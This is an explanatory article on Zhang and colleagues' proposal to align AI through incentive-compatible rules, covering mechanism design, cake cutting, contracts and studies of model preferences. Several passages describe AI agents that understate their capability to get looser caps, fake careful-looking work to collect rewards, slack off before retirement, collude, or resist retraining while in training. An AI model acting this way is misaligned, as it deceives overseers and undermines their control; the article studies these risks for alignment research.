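# Incentive compatibility as a framework for sociotechnical AI alignment: the proposal of Zhang, Yang and colleagues

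## What did Zhang and colleagues propose, and how was it received?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want. Most alignment work tries to shape the system itself, through training data and human feedback. In February 2024 six researchers, most of them at Peking University, proposed shaping the system's surroundings instead. An AI would keep whatever goal its training gave it, and people would arrange the rules, rewards and information it faces so that pursuing this goal produces the outcome they need. Economists call rules that work this way incentive compatible. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) named the task the Incentive Compatibility Sociotechnical Alignment Problem, or ICSAP.

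### The ideas behind the proposal

Zhang and colleagues open with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure of the purpose they put into it. They then divide present alignment work in two. Forward alignment covers everything developers do to make a system behave well, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Backward alignment covers the checks that follow: safety tests, deliberate attacks on the model, attempts to read its internal workings, and governance.

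The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published a study of British mines where new machinery had broken up the small teams that used to run their own stretch of the coal face. The equipment was better, but the results disappointed because the new organisation of work had destroyed much of what made the old teams effective. In the tradition that grew from this study, a sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and institutions that use it and that it affects. Its success depends on both, so a designer has to fit them to each other. For example, a program that ranks job applicants works differently in an office than on a test set once recruiters have learned to rely on it and applicants have learned to tailor their applications to it.

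The concept of incentive compatibility goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, whose 1972 work Zhang and colleagues cite. A set of rules is incentive compatible when each participant does best for itself by reporting honestly or acting as the designer intends. An auction in which the winner pays its own bid is not incentive compatible, because every bidder gains by bidding less than the object is worth to it. Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules so that self-interested agents bring about a desired outcome. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) ranks that theory among the best developed in economics, and adds that developers of current AI systems do not make incentive compatibility an explicit objective.

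### The diagnosis and the position

Zhang and colleagues think that technical and sociotechnical alignment research have failed to connect. Technical work takes an objective as given and improves the data, architecture or training algorithm. It ignores the setting in which people will use the system, which leaves a gap between the contexts of development and deployment. Sociotechnical work considers that setting, but mostly to evaluate and govern AI. Zhang and colleagues cite as examples a list of five difficulties that arise when AI is used in social settings, a three-tier scheme for assessing risk, and a set of dimensions for examining AI research. Such work helps people judge a system but doesn't give them a way to build one that fits its setting.

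The evidence for the first half of this diagnosis is thin. Zhang and colleagues give the everyday example of ChatGPT, which at the time needed carefully written prompts to suit an individual user. But a model that changes its behaviour when a user describes a situation is already adapting to context, if clumsily. A better example would have been a conflict between several parties who want different things, which a prompt cannot easily settle.

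The second half depends on what counts as sociotechnical research. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on the social desirability of language models' behaviour and found that they emphasised technical optimisation and safety constraints. The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as optimisation against preference data. On a broad definition, then, plenty of sociotechnical work does address training, but it does so narrowly. These papers mostly bring in social values through people's ratings of answers, without modelling the values or norms behind the ratings, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues were complaining about.

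Zhang and colleagues argue that incentive compatibility can address the technical and social sides of alignment together, during forward alignment. Training supplies the goal, which is the technical part, while the rules of a particular setting supply the social part. The designer rebuilds only the environment and the rules, and each agent can keep its goal private and unchanged. If this worked, one trained system could serve both a hospital and a marketplace under different rules, without retraining.

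Zhang and colleagues outline three tools. Mechanism design sets rules and payments for agents whose goals the designer cannot see. Contract theory ties an agent's reward to what it does or achieves. In Bayesian persuasion, the designer leaves the rewards unchanged and influences a rational agent by committing in advance to a rule for what information the agent will receive.

The proposal relies heavily on the assumption that an AI behaves like a self-interested economic agent. Zhang and colleagues openly assume that their agents will try to maximise whatever objective training produced. Late in the paper they concede that the standard assumptions of rationality may not fully apply to AI agents, and that complex human needs are hard to define. They are also not quite consistent about whether the agent's goal changes. In the introduction, each agent keeps its goal, but in the caption to the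 overview figure, mechanisms and contracts "adjust" the agent's values. The charitable reading is that payments, like bribes, change what an agent stands to gain from each action but not what it ultimately wants. This matters for safety because an agent whose goal has not changed will go back to pursuing it directly as soon as the payments stop.

### The Sociotechnical Game

Zhang and colleagues model people and machines together in what they call a Sociotechnical Game. It is a Markov game, a standard model of repeated interaction in a changing world. At every step the world is in some state, and each player, human or AI, picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. The players' combined actions, together with chance, determine the next state. The players collect rewards at each step, and the game continues forever.

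A player judges a policy by the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. If R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the value is the expected sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at every step has a total present value of 100, while a single reward of 10 ten steps from now is worth about 3.5. An agent with a low discount factor gives most weight to immediate rewards, so a rule that punishes misconduct only much later will have little effect on its behavior.

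The model is very general, but its basic form omits two things that matter here: a designer who sets the rules, and information that some players have and others lack. Zhang and colleagues say they can add incomplete information when a scenario requires it, and they do so in the part on mechanism design. Their models of contracts and persuasion leave out most of the game and include only one human and one AI. They prove no theorem about the Sociotechnical Game. It is best read as a description of the situation they have in mind, in which many humans and many AIs, each with their own rewards, affect one another over a long time.

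### Two agents and a cake

The paper's worked example is the old problem of dividing a cake. Two AI agents have each learned in training to get as much cake as possible, but their user wants equal shares. Without a rule, whichever agent cuts the cake takes all of it. The user therefore requires the agent that cuts to choose second.

The outcome can be worked out backwards from the last move. Suppose the cutter makes one piece of size x and another of size 1 − x. The chooser takes the larger, so the cutter is left with the smaller. The smaller piece can be at most half the cake, and it is that large only if the cutter cuts exactly in the middle. The user therefore gets an equal division without retraining either agent, though both are as greedy as before.

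This example illustrates the position well and also shows what it assumes. Someone has to enforce the rule, so that the agent that would have taken the whole cake in the first version cannot do so in the second. The agents also have to want the same thing and know that they do. Zhang and colleagues build this into their setting by giving every agent the same appetite and making the size of a share the only thing that counts.

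The result depends on the cutter's and chooser's tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, side by side. The cutter likes both flavours equally, but the chooser likes only chocolate, and the cutter knows this. The cutter now cuts just past the middle of the chocolate, so that one piece holds, say, 52% of the chocolate and no vanilla. The chooser takes that piece because it has more chocolate, even though it is only 26% of the cake. The cutter keeps the remaining 74%, and can get as close to 75% as it likes by cutting closer to the middle of the chocolate.

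Whether this is unfair depends on the measure. The chooser got slightly more than half of what it values and would not swap pieces, but the user asked for equal shares, and the split is roughly one to three. The cutter also did better by exploiting what it knows than it would have by honestly cutting the cake into two pieces it values equally. If it had cut between the flavours, each agent would have received half the cake, and the chooser would have had all the chocolate. Compared with that, the strategic cut gives the cutter about a quarter of the cake more and leaves the chooser with about half as much of what it values.

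A cutter who knows nothing about the chooser's tastes has more reason to cut honestly. Any lopsided cut is risky, because a chooser who prefers vanilla would take the 74% piece. Only cutting into halves guarantees the cutter half. So the rule works when tastes are identical, and works tolerably when the cutter is cautious and doesn't know the chooser's tastes. It fails when one agent can predict the other, and capable AI systems that interact often are likely to be good at predicting each other.

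Zhang and colleagues present the cake as a simple illustration and write that, when users have other needs, one need only search automatically for an incentive compatible mechanism that meets them. But such a mechanism may not exist, even for goals that sound modest. In *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* (2015), Simina Brânzei and Peter Bro Miltersen studied procedures that ask agents where they would cut and how they value pieces. They proved, under mild technical conditions, that if such a procedure uses no randomness and no agent can ever gain by lying, then with two agents the same one always gets the whole cake, and with more than two, at least one always gets nothing.

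In *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2022), Biaoshuai Tao settled a broader question about fixed rules that divide a cake based on agents' full reports of their valuations. Tao proved that no deterministic rule of this kind can both make honest reporting optimal and guarantee each of two agents at least half the cake by its own valuation. This holds even when the valuations take a very simple form and both agents value every part of the cake.

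One way around these theorems is to use a coin toss. A designer can have the cake cut into two pieces that each hold half the chocolate and half the vanilla, and let the coin decide who gets which. An agent that lies about its tastes may change where the cuts fall, but it still has an even chance of either piece, so on average it gets half the cake by its own valuation whatever it reports. The user gets equal shares as well. The drawback is that the chooser ends up with half the vanilla, when it would happily have left all of it to the other agent. Payments are another way around the theorems, if the agents care about something that a designer can pay them in. An automated search must therefore be given both a goal and rules on whether chance and payments are allowed, and sometimes it will be able to find only an approximation.

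### Publication and reception

The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 20 February 2024, and a second version followed on 1 March. On 16 June 2025, Zhang and colleagues posted a third version, retitled *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems*. The new title adds governance, but the abstract still describes the same problem and the same three tools. The retitled paper appeared on pages 370 to 380 of the proceedings of AGI 2025, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Reykjavik in August 2025. Zhang lists it as an oral presentation there. Some copies of the 2024 draft are labelled "ICML", after a leading machine learning conference, but the label comes from the conference's document template, and there is no record that ICML accepted the paper.

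No substantial published critique of the proposal seems to exist. Dönmez and Falenska's 2026 survey of sociotechnical alignment does not cite it, but this is limited evidence of neglect, because they drew their 281 papers from a single archive of research on language technology, up to August 2025, and the ICSAP paper was published elsewhere. The stem "sociotech" occurs in only four abstracts and no titles in that archive from 2022 onwards. However, their discussion of related surveys does extend beyond the archive and includes the framework of forward and backward alignment on which Zhang and colleagues rely.

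The survey is still relevant to ICSAP because Dönmez and Falenska conclude that research in their field suffers less from a lack of methods than from a lack of precision about what counts as desirable, for whom and on what grounds. Their annotators most often labelled a paper's alignment target "underspecified". ICSAP offers methods, but a designer of rules has to start with a ranking of outcomes. In the cake example, the user supplies that ranking by asking for equal shares. A hospital or a city would first have to agree on one.

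Zhang's later work addresses the question that the 2024 proposal left to the user, namely what a group of people wants, though none of it tests the proposal itself. Zhang and seven co-authors wrote *PoliCon*, a test of how well language models achieve different kinds of political consensus, which Zhang lists as an ICLR 2026 paper. A tutorial by Zhang covers the use of language models as mediators that infer preferences from large numbers of written opinions and then draft statements that different groups could accept. In the essay *The Three-Layer Paradigm for Implementing Sociotechnical AI Alignment*, Zhang tries to reconcile the definitions of a sociotechnical system that researchers use at different scales, and to put the resulting alignment problems in computable form.

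Interest in the general approach has grown separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists economic and game theory among the research areas of its Alignment Project. The aim stated in AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, to find incentives and mechanisms that lead strategic AI agents to desirable outcomes, is close to that of ICSAP. The page suggests that others find this direction promising, but it does not mention Zhang and colleagues and so does not endorse their version.

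It also raises problems that the 2024 paper does not address. Economists usually treat an agent's preferences as fixed, but developers can change an AI's preferences through further training. AISI points out that an AI that knows it is in training may act to avoid the change. Its behaviour during training would then be a poor guide to the goal that the rules are supposed to harness. AISI also asks how well a safety mechanism works when the AI can take actions that the designers never anticipated. In the cake example, an agent might find a way to eat the cake before anyone has cut it.

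## Can rules and payments lead AI agents with hidden goals to a fair outcome?

In the cake example, the user knew what both agents wanted. Mechanism design is mainly for cases where the designer doesn't know this, and the usual introductory example is an auction. Suppose bidder A values an item at 10 and bidder B values it at 7, and each knows only its own value. The seller collects sealed bids and gives the item to the higher bidder, who pays the lower bid. If both bid honestly, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

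Neither bidder can do better by lying. A's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so a false bid matters only when it changes the winner, and then it hurts A. Winning is worth 10 to A, so if A bid 8 and B bid 9, A would miss a gain of 1. If A bid 12 and B bid 11, A would pay 11 and lose 1. Economists measure the incentive to lie by regret, the most that an agent could gain by misreporting. Both bidders in this auction have zero regret.

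Suppose instead that the winner pays its own bid. If A bids honestly, it pays 10 and gains nothing. It could have gained almost 3 by bidding just above 7, so its regret is about 3. B's regret is still zero, because B could win only by paying more than 10 for an item it values at 7.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism extends the second-price auction to many items by charging each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. If A wins an item that B would otherwise have had, and the item is worth 7 to B, A pays 7. Zhang and colleagues present both mechanisms as models of incentive compatibility. Both maximise the total value that participants get, which is a different goal from fairness, and B gets nothing in this example. There is no comparable general method for producing equal shares, so a designer who wants them has to look for suitable rules case by case.

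### What the revelation principle guarantees

The revelation principle shows that any outcome participants reach through strategic play in equilibrium can also be reached under rules that make honesty optimal. In an equilibrium, no participant gains by changing its own strategy. A designer can replace the original rules with a machine that takes each participant's reported type (what it knows about itself and the designer does not) and plays the equilibrium strategy for that type on its behalf. Lying would only make the machine play another type's strategy, which wouldn't benefit the participant, so honesty is optimal and the outcome is the same as before.

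For example, suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 and the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium, both bid half their value. In the honest version of this auction, bidders report their true values and a machine bids half of what each reports, so A wins and pays 5. Honesty was A's best choice on average, given what it knew about B. But the machine bid only 3.5 for B, so A could have reported a value just above 7, still won, and saved almost 1.5.

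The survey *Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) makes this distinction between two standards. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires honesty to be best whatever values the others have, while Bayesian incentive compatibility requires it to be best only on average. The second-price auction meets the stricter standard, but the halving machine meets only the weaker one.

Zhang and colleagues call incentive compatibility a "free lunch" because of the revelation principle, but the principle adds no outcomes beyond those that some set of rules could already reach. If no rule that induces honest reporting can produce an outcome, then no rule that tolerates lying can produce it either, under the same equilibrium concept. A designer therefore can't escape the impossibility theorems for cake cutting just by allowing agents to lie.

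The principle also doesn't guarantee that agents will settle on the honest equilibrium. Suppose that in the second-price auction B bids 20 and A bids 0. B gets the item for nothing, so it has no reason to change its bid. Neither does A, which could win only by bidding above 20 and paying 20. This is also an equilibrium, and it gives the item to the bidder who values it less.

### Searching for rules automatically

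Zhang and colleagues apply this to AI by treating an agent's type as its reward function, the quantity it tries to maximise. The designer chooses an allocation rule and a payment rule. The allocation rule changes what happens when the agents act, for instance which agent gets the next hour on a shared computer. The payment rule directly adds to or subtracts from an agent's utility. Each agent's total utility is the discounted sum of its own rewards under the allocation rule, plus its payment.

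An automated procedure, such as training a neural network, then searches for the pair of rules that minimises

loss = −F + α × (total regret of all agents)

Here F is a score for the social value that people want, such as fairness, and α sets how heavily regret counts against it. Suppose the search compares two rules. Rule 1 has a social value of 0.9 and a total regret of 0.2, while rule 2 has a social value of 0.7 and no regret. With α = 0.5 the losses are −0.8 and −0.7, so the search picks rule 1, under which some agent can gain by lying. With α = 2 the losses are −0.5 and −0.7, so it picks rule 2, under which no agent can.

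This method comes from auction design. In work first released in 2017, Paul Dütting and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of bidders' values to find auctions that raise as much revenue as possible while keeping regret low. The resulting auctions are approximately incentive compatible, meaning that no agent can gain more than some small amount by lying. They are only approximately so partly because the loss trades regret off against revenue, and partly because the training procedure estimates regret by searching for profitable lies in a sample of cases and can miss some.

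A small regret is tolerable when the bidders are people who won't bother to lie for a tiny gain. It is less reassuring with an AI that maximises its reward, because it will take any gain it can find and may search for lies more thoroughly than the training procedure did. A small regret also doesn't limit how much other people lose. An agent that is almost indifferent between two outcomes gains little by misreporting its preference, but the people affected may care a great deal.

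Researchers have since removed the approximation for some auctions. GemNet, which Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and David Parkes introduced in 2024, offers each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' reports. A bidder can't improve its menu by lying, so honesty is exactly optimal. The hard part is ensuring that bidders never together choose more items than the seller has, which GemNet guarantees by adjusting prices after training.

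Doing the same for AI agents would be much harder. A bidder's type in an auction is a short list of numbers, but an AI's reward function assigns a value to every action in every situation. A designer would have to sample from the reward functions that AI systems might plausibly have. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the type could instead be the parameters of the agent's neural network, which the developer already has. But nobody can reliably infer a goal from those parameters, so asking the agent to report them would achieve little.

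The loss also omits individual rationality, which Zhang and colleagues list as a fundamental condition. It requires that no participant do worse by taking part than by staying out. An AI may have no formal right to stay out, but if it can get what it wants by going around the rules, a designer needs some version of this condition.

### A fairness score with the wrong sign

For the cake, Zhang and colleagues define the fairness score F through the largest gap between any two agents' shares. As printed in the 2024 version, their equation 5 states that for any two ways of dividing the cake, f₁ and f₂,

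if gap(f₁) ≤ gap(f₂), then F(f₁) ≤ F(f₂).

This condition is backwards. If f₁ is an equal split and f₂ gives one agent everything, f₁ has the smaller gap, so the condition gives it a fairness score no higher than that of f₂. Because the loss contains −F, minimising the loss favours a higher F. The simplest score that fits the printed condition is the gap itself, which gives f₁ a loss of 0 and f₂ a loss of −1, so the search would choose f₂ over f₁.

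The regret penalty would not catch the mistake. A rule that always gives the whole cake to the same agent, whatever anyone reports, has zero regret because nobody has a reason to lie. The search would end up with the outcome that the cake example was supposed to prevent.

This is surely a slip, since F is described as fairness in the text, and reversing the final inequality fixes it. It still illustrates a risk of the method, because an optimiser will pursue what the formula actually rewards, even when a human reader can see what it was supposed to mean. Even the corrected formula scores throwing the cake away as highly as cutting it in half, because the two agents' shares are equal in both cases. The designer would have to add that the agents must receive the whole cake.

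### Can a formula settle what is fair?

There are many other ways to define fairness. An article on cake cutting in the science magazine Nautilus distinguishes divisions in which nobody envies anyone else's piece, divisions that nobody can improve on without harming someone, and divisions in which everyone values their own piece equally. A procedure that achieves one may not achieve the others. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) notes that fairness in software also has several quantifiable definitions, and that some interpretations can inadvertently harm the groups they aim to protect.

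Suppose a hospital asks an AI to assign eight nurses to two wards, one with 30 patients and the other with 10. The gap formula scores four nurses each as equal. Assigning six nurses to the larger ward and two to the smaller would give both wards one nurse for every five patients, but the formula scores that split as unfair. Someone could write a better formula that compares nurses per patient, but staff on a ward with sicker patients would object to it.

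In a 2019 paper, Andrew Selbst and four co-authors took this argument further. They argued that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that mathematics alone cannot settle what it requires. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper's list of five difficulties. Their proposal can accommodate context best, because a designer can change F from one setting to the next. Contestability is harder to accommodate. Patients can challenge a manager's decision and sometimes change the policy behind it, but in this construction someone has to fix F before the search begins, and there is no way to appeal against it.

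Zhang and colleagues concede some of this. They list the adaptability of mechanisms to "complex social values like fairness and justice" as a pressing concern. They also cite research on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold. The veil could be part of a fair procedure for choosing F, but their construction doesn't include such a procedure.

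Much of the information about what people want would come from their feedback, but without the right incentives they might put in little effort or answer dishonestly. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan apply incentive compatibility to this problem in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. Their mechanism is meant to improve the training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues want to influence the AI after it has acquired its goal.

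### When agents act as well as report

In Zhang and colleagues' proposed construction, the mechanism works out each agent's policy from its report, so the agent can misbehave only by misreporting. But AI agents now run code and place trades themselves. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) developed a theory for such agents in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, with a grant from AISI's Alignment Project. They don't cite Zhang and colleagues, but they share the idea of shaping an AI's behaviour through incentives without having to understand its internal workings.

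In their model, an agent's type includes both its preferences and its capabilities (what it can do and what it can find out), and the designer knows neither. An agent can hide an ability but can't fake one, which limits the lies the designer has to worry about. For example, a strong chess player can lose on purpose, but a weak one can't beat a grandmaster by pretending to be strong.

The agent first reports its type. The mechanism then recommends an action for each situation and attaches rewards to actions or forbids some of them. The agent then learns something about the situation and acts. Incentive compatibility now requires both honesty and obedience. The designer also has to deter the agent from misreporting its type and then ignoring the recommendation.

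Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simple model. The right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It might be the share of a company's servers that a job needs. Only the AI sees θ. If the AI takes action a, the human's loss is (a − θ)² and the AI's is (a − θ − b)². The AI's loss is therefore lowest when it overshoots θ by b, its bias.

If b = 0.25, an AI that chooses freely always uses 0.25 too much, and the human's loss is 0.0625. If the human instead fixes the action at 0.5, the average loss is worse, about 0.083. The best cap on the AI's action is 1 − b, or 0.75, which lowers the average loss to about 0.042. The cap limits the AI whenever the job needs more than half the servers, and the right amount in those cases averages 0.75.

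A more biased AI should therefore face a tighter cap. In the model, an AI's capability is the largest action it can take. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows how bias varies with capability, but not how capable a particular AI is. The designer asks the AI to report its capability and sets the cap based on that report.

Suppose more capable systems are less biased, with bias b = 0.5 − 0.4c at capability c. An AI with c = 0.9 has a bias of 0.14, so its ideal cap is 0.86. If it claimed a capability of only 0.6, it would get a cap of 0.6, so it has no reason to understate its capability. A weaker and more biased AI would prefer the looser cap but can't demonstrate the capability required for it. The designer does as well as if it had known every AI's capability and bias.

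Asking AIs to report their capability gains nothing, however, if more capable systems are more biased. With b = 0.4c − 0.1, the ideal cap is 0.78 for an AI with c = 0.8 but only 0.70 for one with c = 1, so the stronger AI would claim to be the weaker one to get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can then do no better than set the same cap for everyone. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best common cap is about 0.75. If bias instead peaks at middling capability, the designer should treat middling systems alike and relax the cap for those that can prove they are more capable.

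So the value of asking depends on whether bias falls or rises as AI systems become more capable, an empirical question that can't be settled with the model. The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that capability reveals bias. If two equally capable systems could have very different goals, the designer would not know which cap to use even after an honest report of capability. Bergemann and colleagues describe their applications as deliberately stylised.

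Caps are a blunt instrument, and rewards can do better. Suppose the designer knows b and charges the AI 2b for each unit of action. The AI's payoff becomes

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² − 2bθ − b²

Only the first term on the right depends on the action, so the AI does best by choosing a = θ, which is what the human wants. The designer needs to know b but doesn't need to observe θ. Bergemann and colleagues consider letting a weaker AI choose the charge, if it can observe the stronger one's bias. If the weaker AI can set any charge, it steers the stronger one towards its own preferred action. They prove that a restricted menu of reward schedules prevents this, as long as the weaker AI's bias stays within a known limit. If the weaker AI picks the wrong schedule, the stronger AI will sometimes take an extreme action, and the weaker AI loses more from this than it could have gained.

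In theory, the designer can achieve even more with several agents. Bergemann and colleagues show that if agents of different types hold different beliefs about one another, the designer can bring about any outcome, including an equal division of a cake. The designer pays each agent according to how well its report predicts the others' reports, using a scoring rule that gives an agent its highest expected score when it states its true beliefs. Because beliefs differ by type, an honest report reveals the agent's type, and the designer can then add rewards that cancel whatever the agent would have gained by pursuing its own goal.

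This requires rewards that cost the designer nothing and can be as large as necessary, and agents that respond to them. The designer must also be able to infer each agent's type from its beliefs. This may fail for copies of one model that have the same beliefs about everyone else but have picked up different goals from their instructions. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that the desired behaviour is one possible equilibrium. They leave ruling out the others, including those in which agents collude, to future work. AI agents could still reach a different equilibrium, as the two bidders in the second-price auction do when one bids 20 and the other bids nothing.

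## Can a contract make an AI serve the human it works for?

Contract theory usually starts with a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who does it. The agent knows things that the principal doesn't, which may include its type, such as how able or willing it is, and its action, such as how hard it works. A contract ties the agent's reward to something the principal can observe.

Suppose careful work costs the agent 8 and succeeds nine times in ten, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds one time in ten. Success is worth 20 to the principal, who sees only whether the job succeeded. If the principal pays p for success, careful work earns the agent 0.9p − 8 on average and careless work earns 0.1p. The agent has reason to work carefully only if p is at least 10. If p is 10, the principal pays 9 on average and keeps 9, whereas it would average only 2 by paying nothing and accepting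 careless work.

A contract normally has to satisfy two constraints. Incentive compatibility means that the agent prefers the intended action to any other, and individual rationality (also called participation) means that the agent is no worse off accepting the contract than refusing it. A payment of 10 meets both, since the agent gains 1 on average. If the principal could watch the agent work, it could pay 8 for careful work and nothing otherwise, so being unable to watch costs it 1.

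### A contract with a reputation

Zhang and colleagues write v for the human's utility and u for the AI's own. The human doesn't know the AI's type, only how likely each type is. The contract is an incentive g that depends on how well the human does, so g = f(v). It reaches the AI through a reputation r, which mixes the AI's past record with its latest result:

r_t = λr_(t−1) + (1 − λ)g_t

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. The AI's total utility in period t is u_t + r_t. The human works out what the AI would do under each possible incentive and picks the incentive that leads to the best action for the human.

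For example, suppose fast work gives the AI a payoff of 5 and the human 0, while careful work gives the AI 3 and the human 10. Let g = kv, where k sets the strength of the incentive, and let λ = 0, so that only the latest result counts. Careful work is then worth 3 + 10k to the AI, which is more than the 5 from fast work if k is above 0.2.

With λ = 0.9, only a tenth of the new incentive enters the reputation at once, so careful work adds k in the current period instead of 10k. An AI that counts only the current period, as in Zhang and colleagues' equation for its choice, works carefully only if k is above 2.

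An AI that looks ahead needs much less. The boost to its reputation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each period, and if the AI also discounts the future by 0.9 per period, the boost is worth

k(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = k/0.19

in total. This exceeds the 2 that the AI gives up if k is above about 0.38.

This only works while enough periods remain before the AI is retired. With k = 0.5, an AI that knows its retirement date works carefully until six periods remain, then switches to fast work. This is a practical problem because AI developers often replace their models.

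Reputation is also less useful in this model than it sounds. The slower it builds, the longer the AI waits for its reward, so an impatient AI always needs a larger k than it would if the human rewarded it at once. In economics, by contrast, reputation is valuable because it can lead a supplier to keep a promise that no court would enforce. The contract is self-enforcing if the supplier would lose more if the buyer took its future business elsewhere than it would gain by cheating. Zhang and colleagues call their contract self-enforcing too, but they simply add reputation to the AI's utility without explaining why an AI would care about it.

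### When payment is free

The human in this model maximises v, and the AI's reward is not subtracted from it, so the human has no reason to look for the smallest k that works. The human could set k at 1,000, and the AI would care about little except v. In the earlier example, the principal had to weigh the value of success against the cost of paying for it, and that trade-off is much of what makes contract design difficult.

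When payment is free, nearly all the difficulty is in measuring v. Zhang and colleagues chose self-enforcing contracts because people find it hard to monitor what AI systems do. But a human who can't tell how well the AI has done can't calculate g either. Suppose the AI has a third option, which is to do work that looks careful but isn't. This gives the AI 4 and the human 0, but the human scores it as 10. The AI gets 4 + 10k from faking and 3 + 10k from careful work, so it fakes however large k is.

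Zhang and colleagues don't write down either of the two standard constraints on their contract. In their equation for the AI's choice, the AI also maximises its average utility over all types, even though it knows its own type. Averaging hides the problem that contracts for hidden types are meant to solve. Suppose half of all AIs lose 2 by working carefully and the other half lose 4. With λ = 0 and k = 0.35, careful work brings 3.5, which is more than the average loss of 3, so every AI works carefully according to the equation. But the half that lose 4 would work fast, because their loss is more than 3.5.

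Some of this is easy to fix. The human could maximise v minus the cost of payment, and each AI could choose according to its own type. The hard parts are measuring v and finding something to pay the AIs with.

### What could count as payment to an AI?

One candidate is the reward that developers use in training. It changes behaviour by changing the model, whereas ICSAP was supposed to leave the AI's goal alone and change its surroundings. After training, a human would have to offer something the system already wants, perhaps computing power, wider permissions or a choice of tasks. This requires the system to have reasonably stable preferences and to act on them when someone makes an offer.

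The best-known evidence for stable preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome they preferred. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. The largest models also named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time when asked open-ended questions.

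Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, which gives distant rewards more weight than the constant discount rate in the reputation example does. This would help a slow-building reputation work as an incentive, but the dollars were hypothetical and the model had no use for them.

A designer who raises the payment in a contract also needs to know that the AI won't find the offer less attractive. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested something close to this. They wrote three better and three worse versions of each of 100 statements from the same list, and compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a statement less often when it gets better. This standard is strict, since one small dip among the seven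 versions counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 met it in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply rise with size.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested incentives that might matter to an AI itself. In a simple game, models could score the most points by accepting shutdown, deletion, human oversight or less computing power, or could give up a point in return for free time. The researchers varied the size of each penalty or reward. Of 48 combinations of model and incentive, only five showed coherent trade-offs, and 26 showed no trade-offs at all. However, the prompt told models that their goal was to maximise points, so a model that ignored a threat of deletion may just have been following instructions.

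The evidence is more encouraging when models have to carry out the tasks they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models this way. When offered a shorter or longer version of a task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. They also strongly preferred questions that called for what the researchers call leisure, the sort of thing models write when left to themselves. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

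So these models may have something like an aversion to tedious work, and leisure could serve as a reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that such preferences could be a basis for trade between humans and AIs. But choosing a pleasant task is different from working harder at a dull one to get a pleasant one later.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first estimated seven models' preferences among outcomes such as policies and lives saved in different countries. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was chosen as the best. Other language models judged the work without knowing what the writers had been promised.

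When a model worked for an outcome it ranked highly, the result beat its work for an outcome it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models were capable of better work, since simply telling them to try hard improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse than promising nothing.

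This is the most direct evidence against contracts with current models, though it has limits. The rewards went to other people or to political causes, and a model might reasonably have doubted that the sponsor existed. No one offered the models leisure or computing power and then delivered it. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found a related result in simulated tasks, where incentives that only restated an agent's existing objective had little effect, unlike penalties that were part of the task's reward structure. A promise of reward in a prompt is therefore probably not a reliable incentive for a language model.

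### Contracts with gaps

Even an AI that responds to payment needs a contract that covers the right things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that no contract can do this fully. Perfect alignment would require a contract that specifies the reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can foresee all of these, and some things that matter are too hard to describe or check. The reward functions that developers write for AI systems are incomplete for the same reasons. Neither version of Zhang and colleagues' paper cites this work, although a longer version of it appeared in 2018 and bears directly on their use of contracts.

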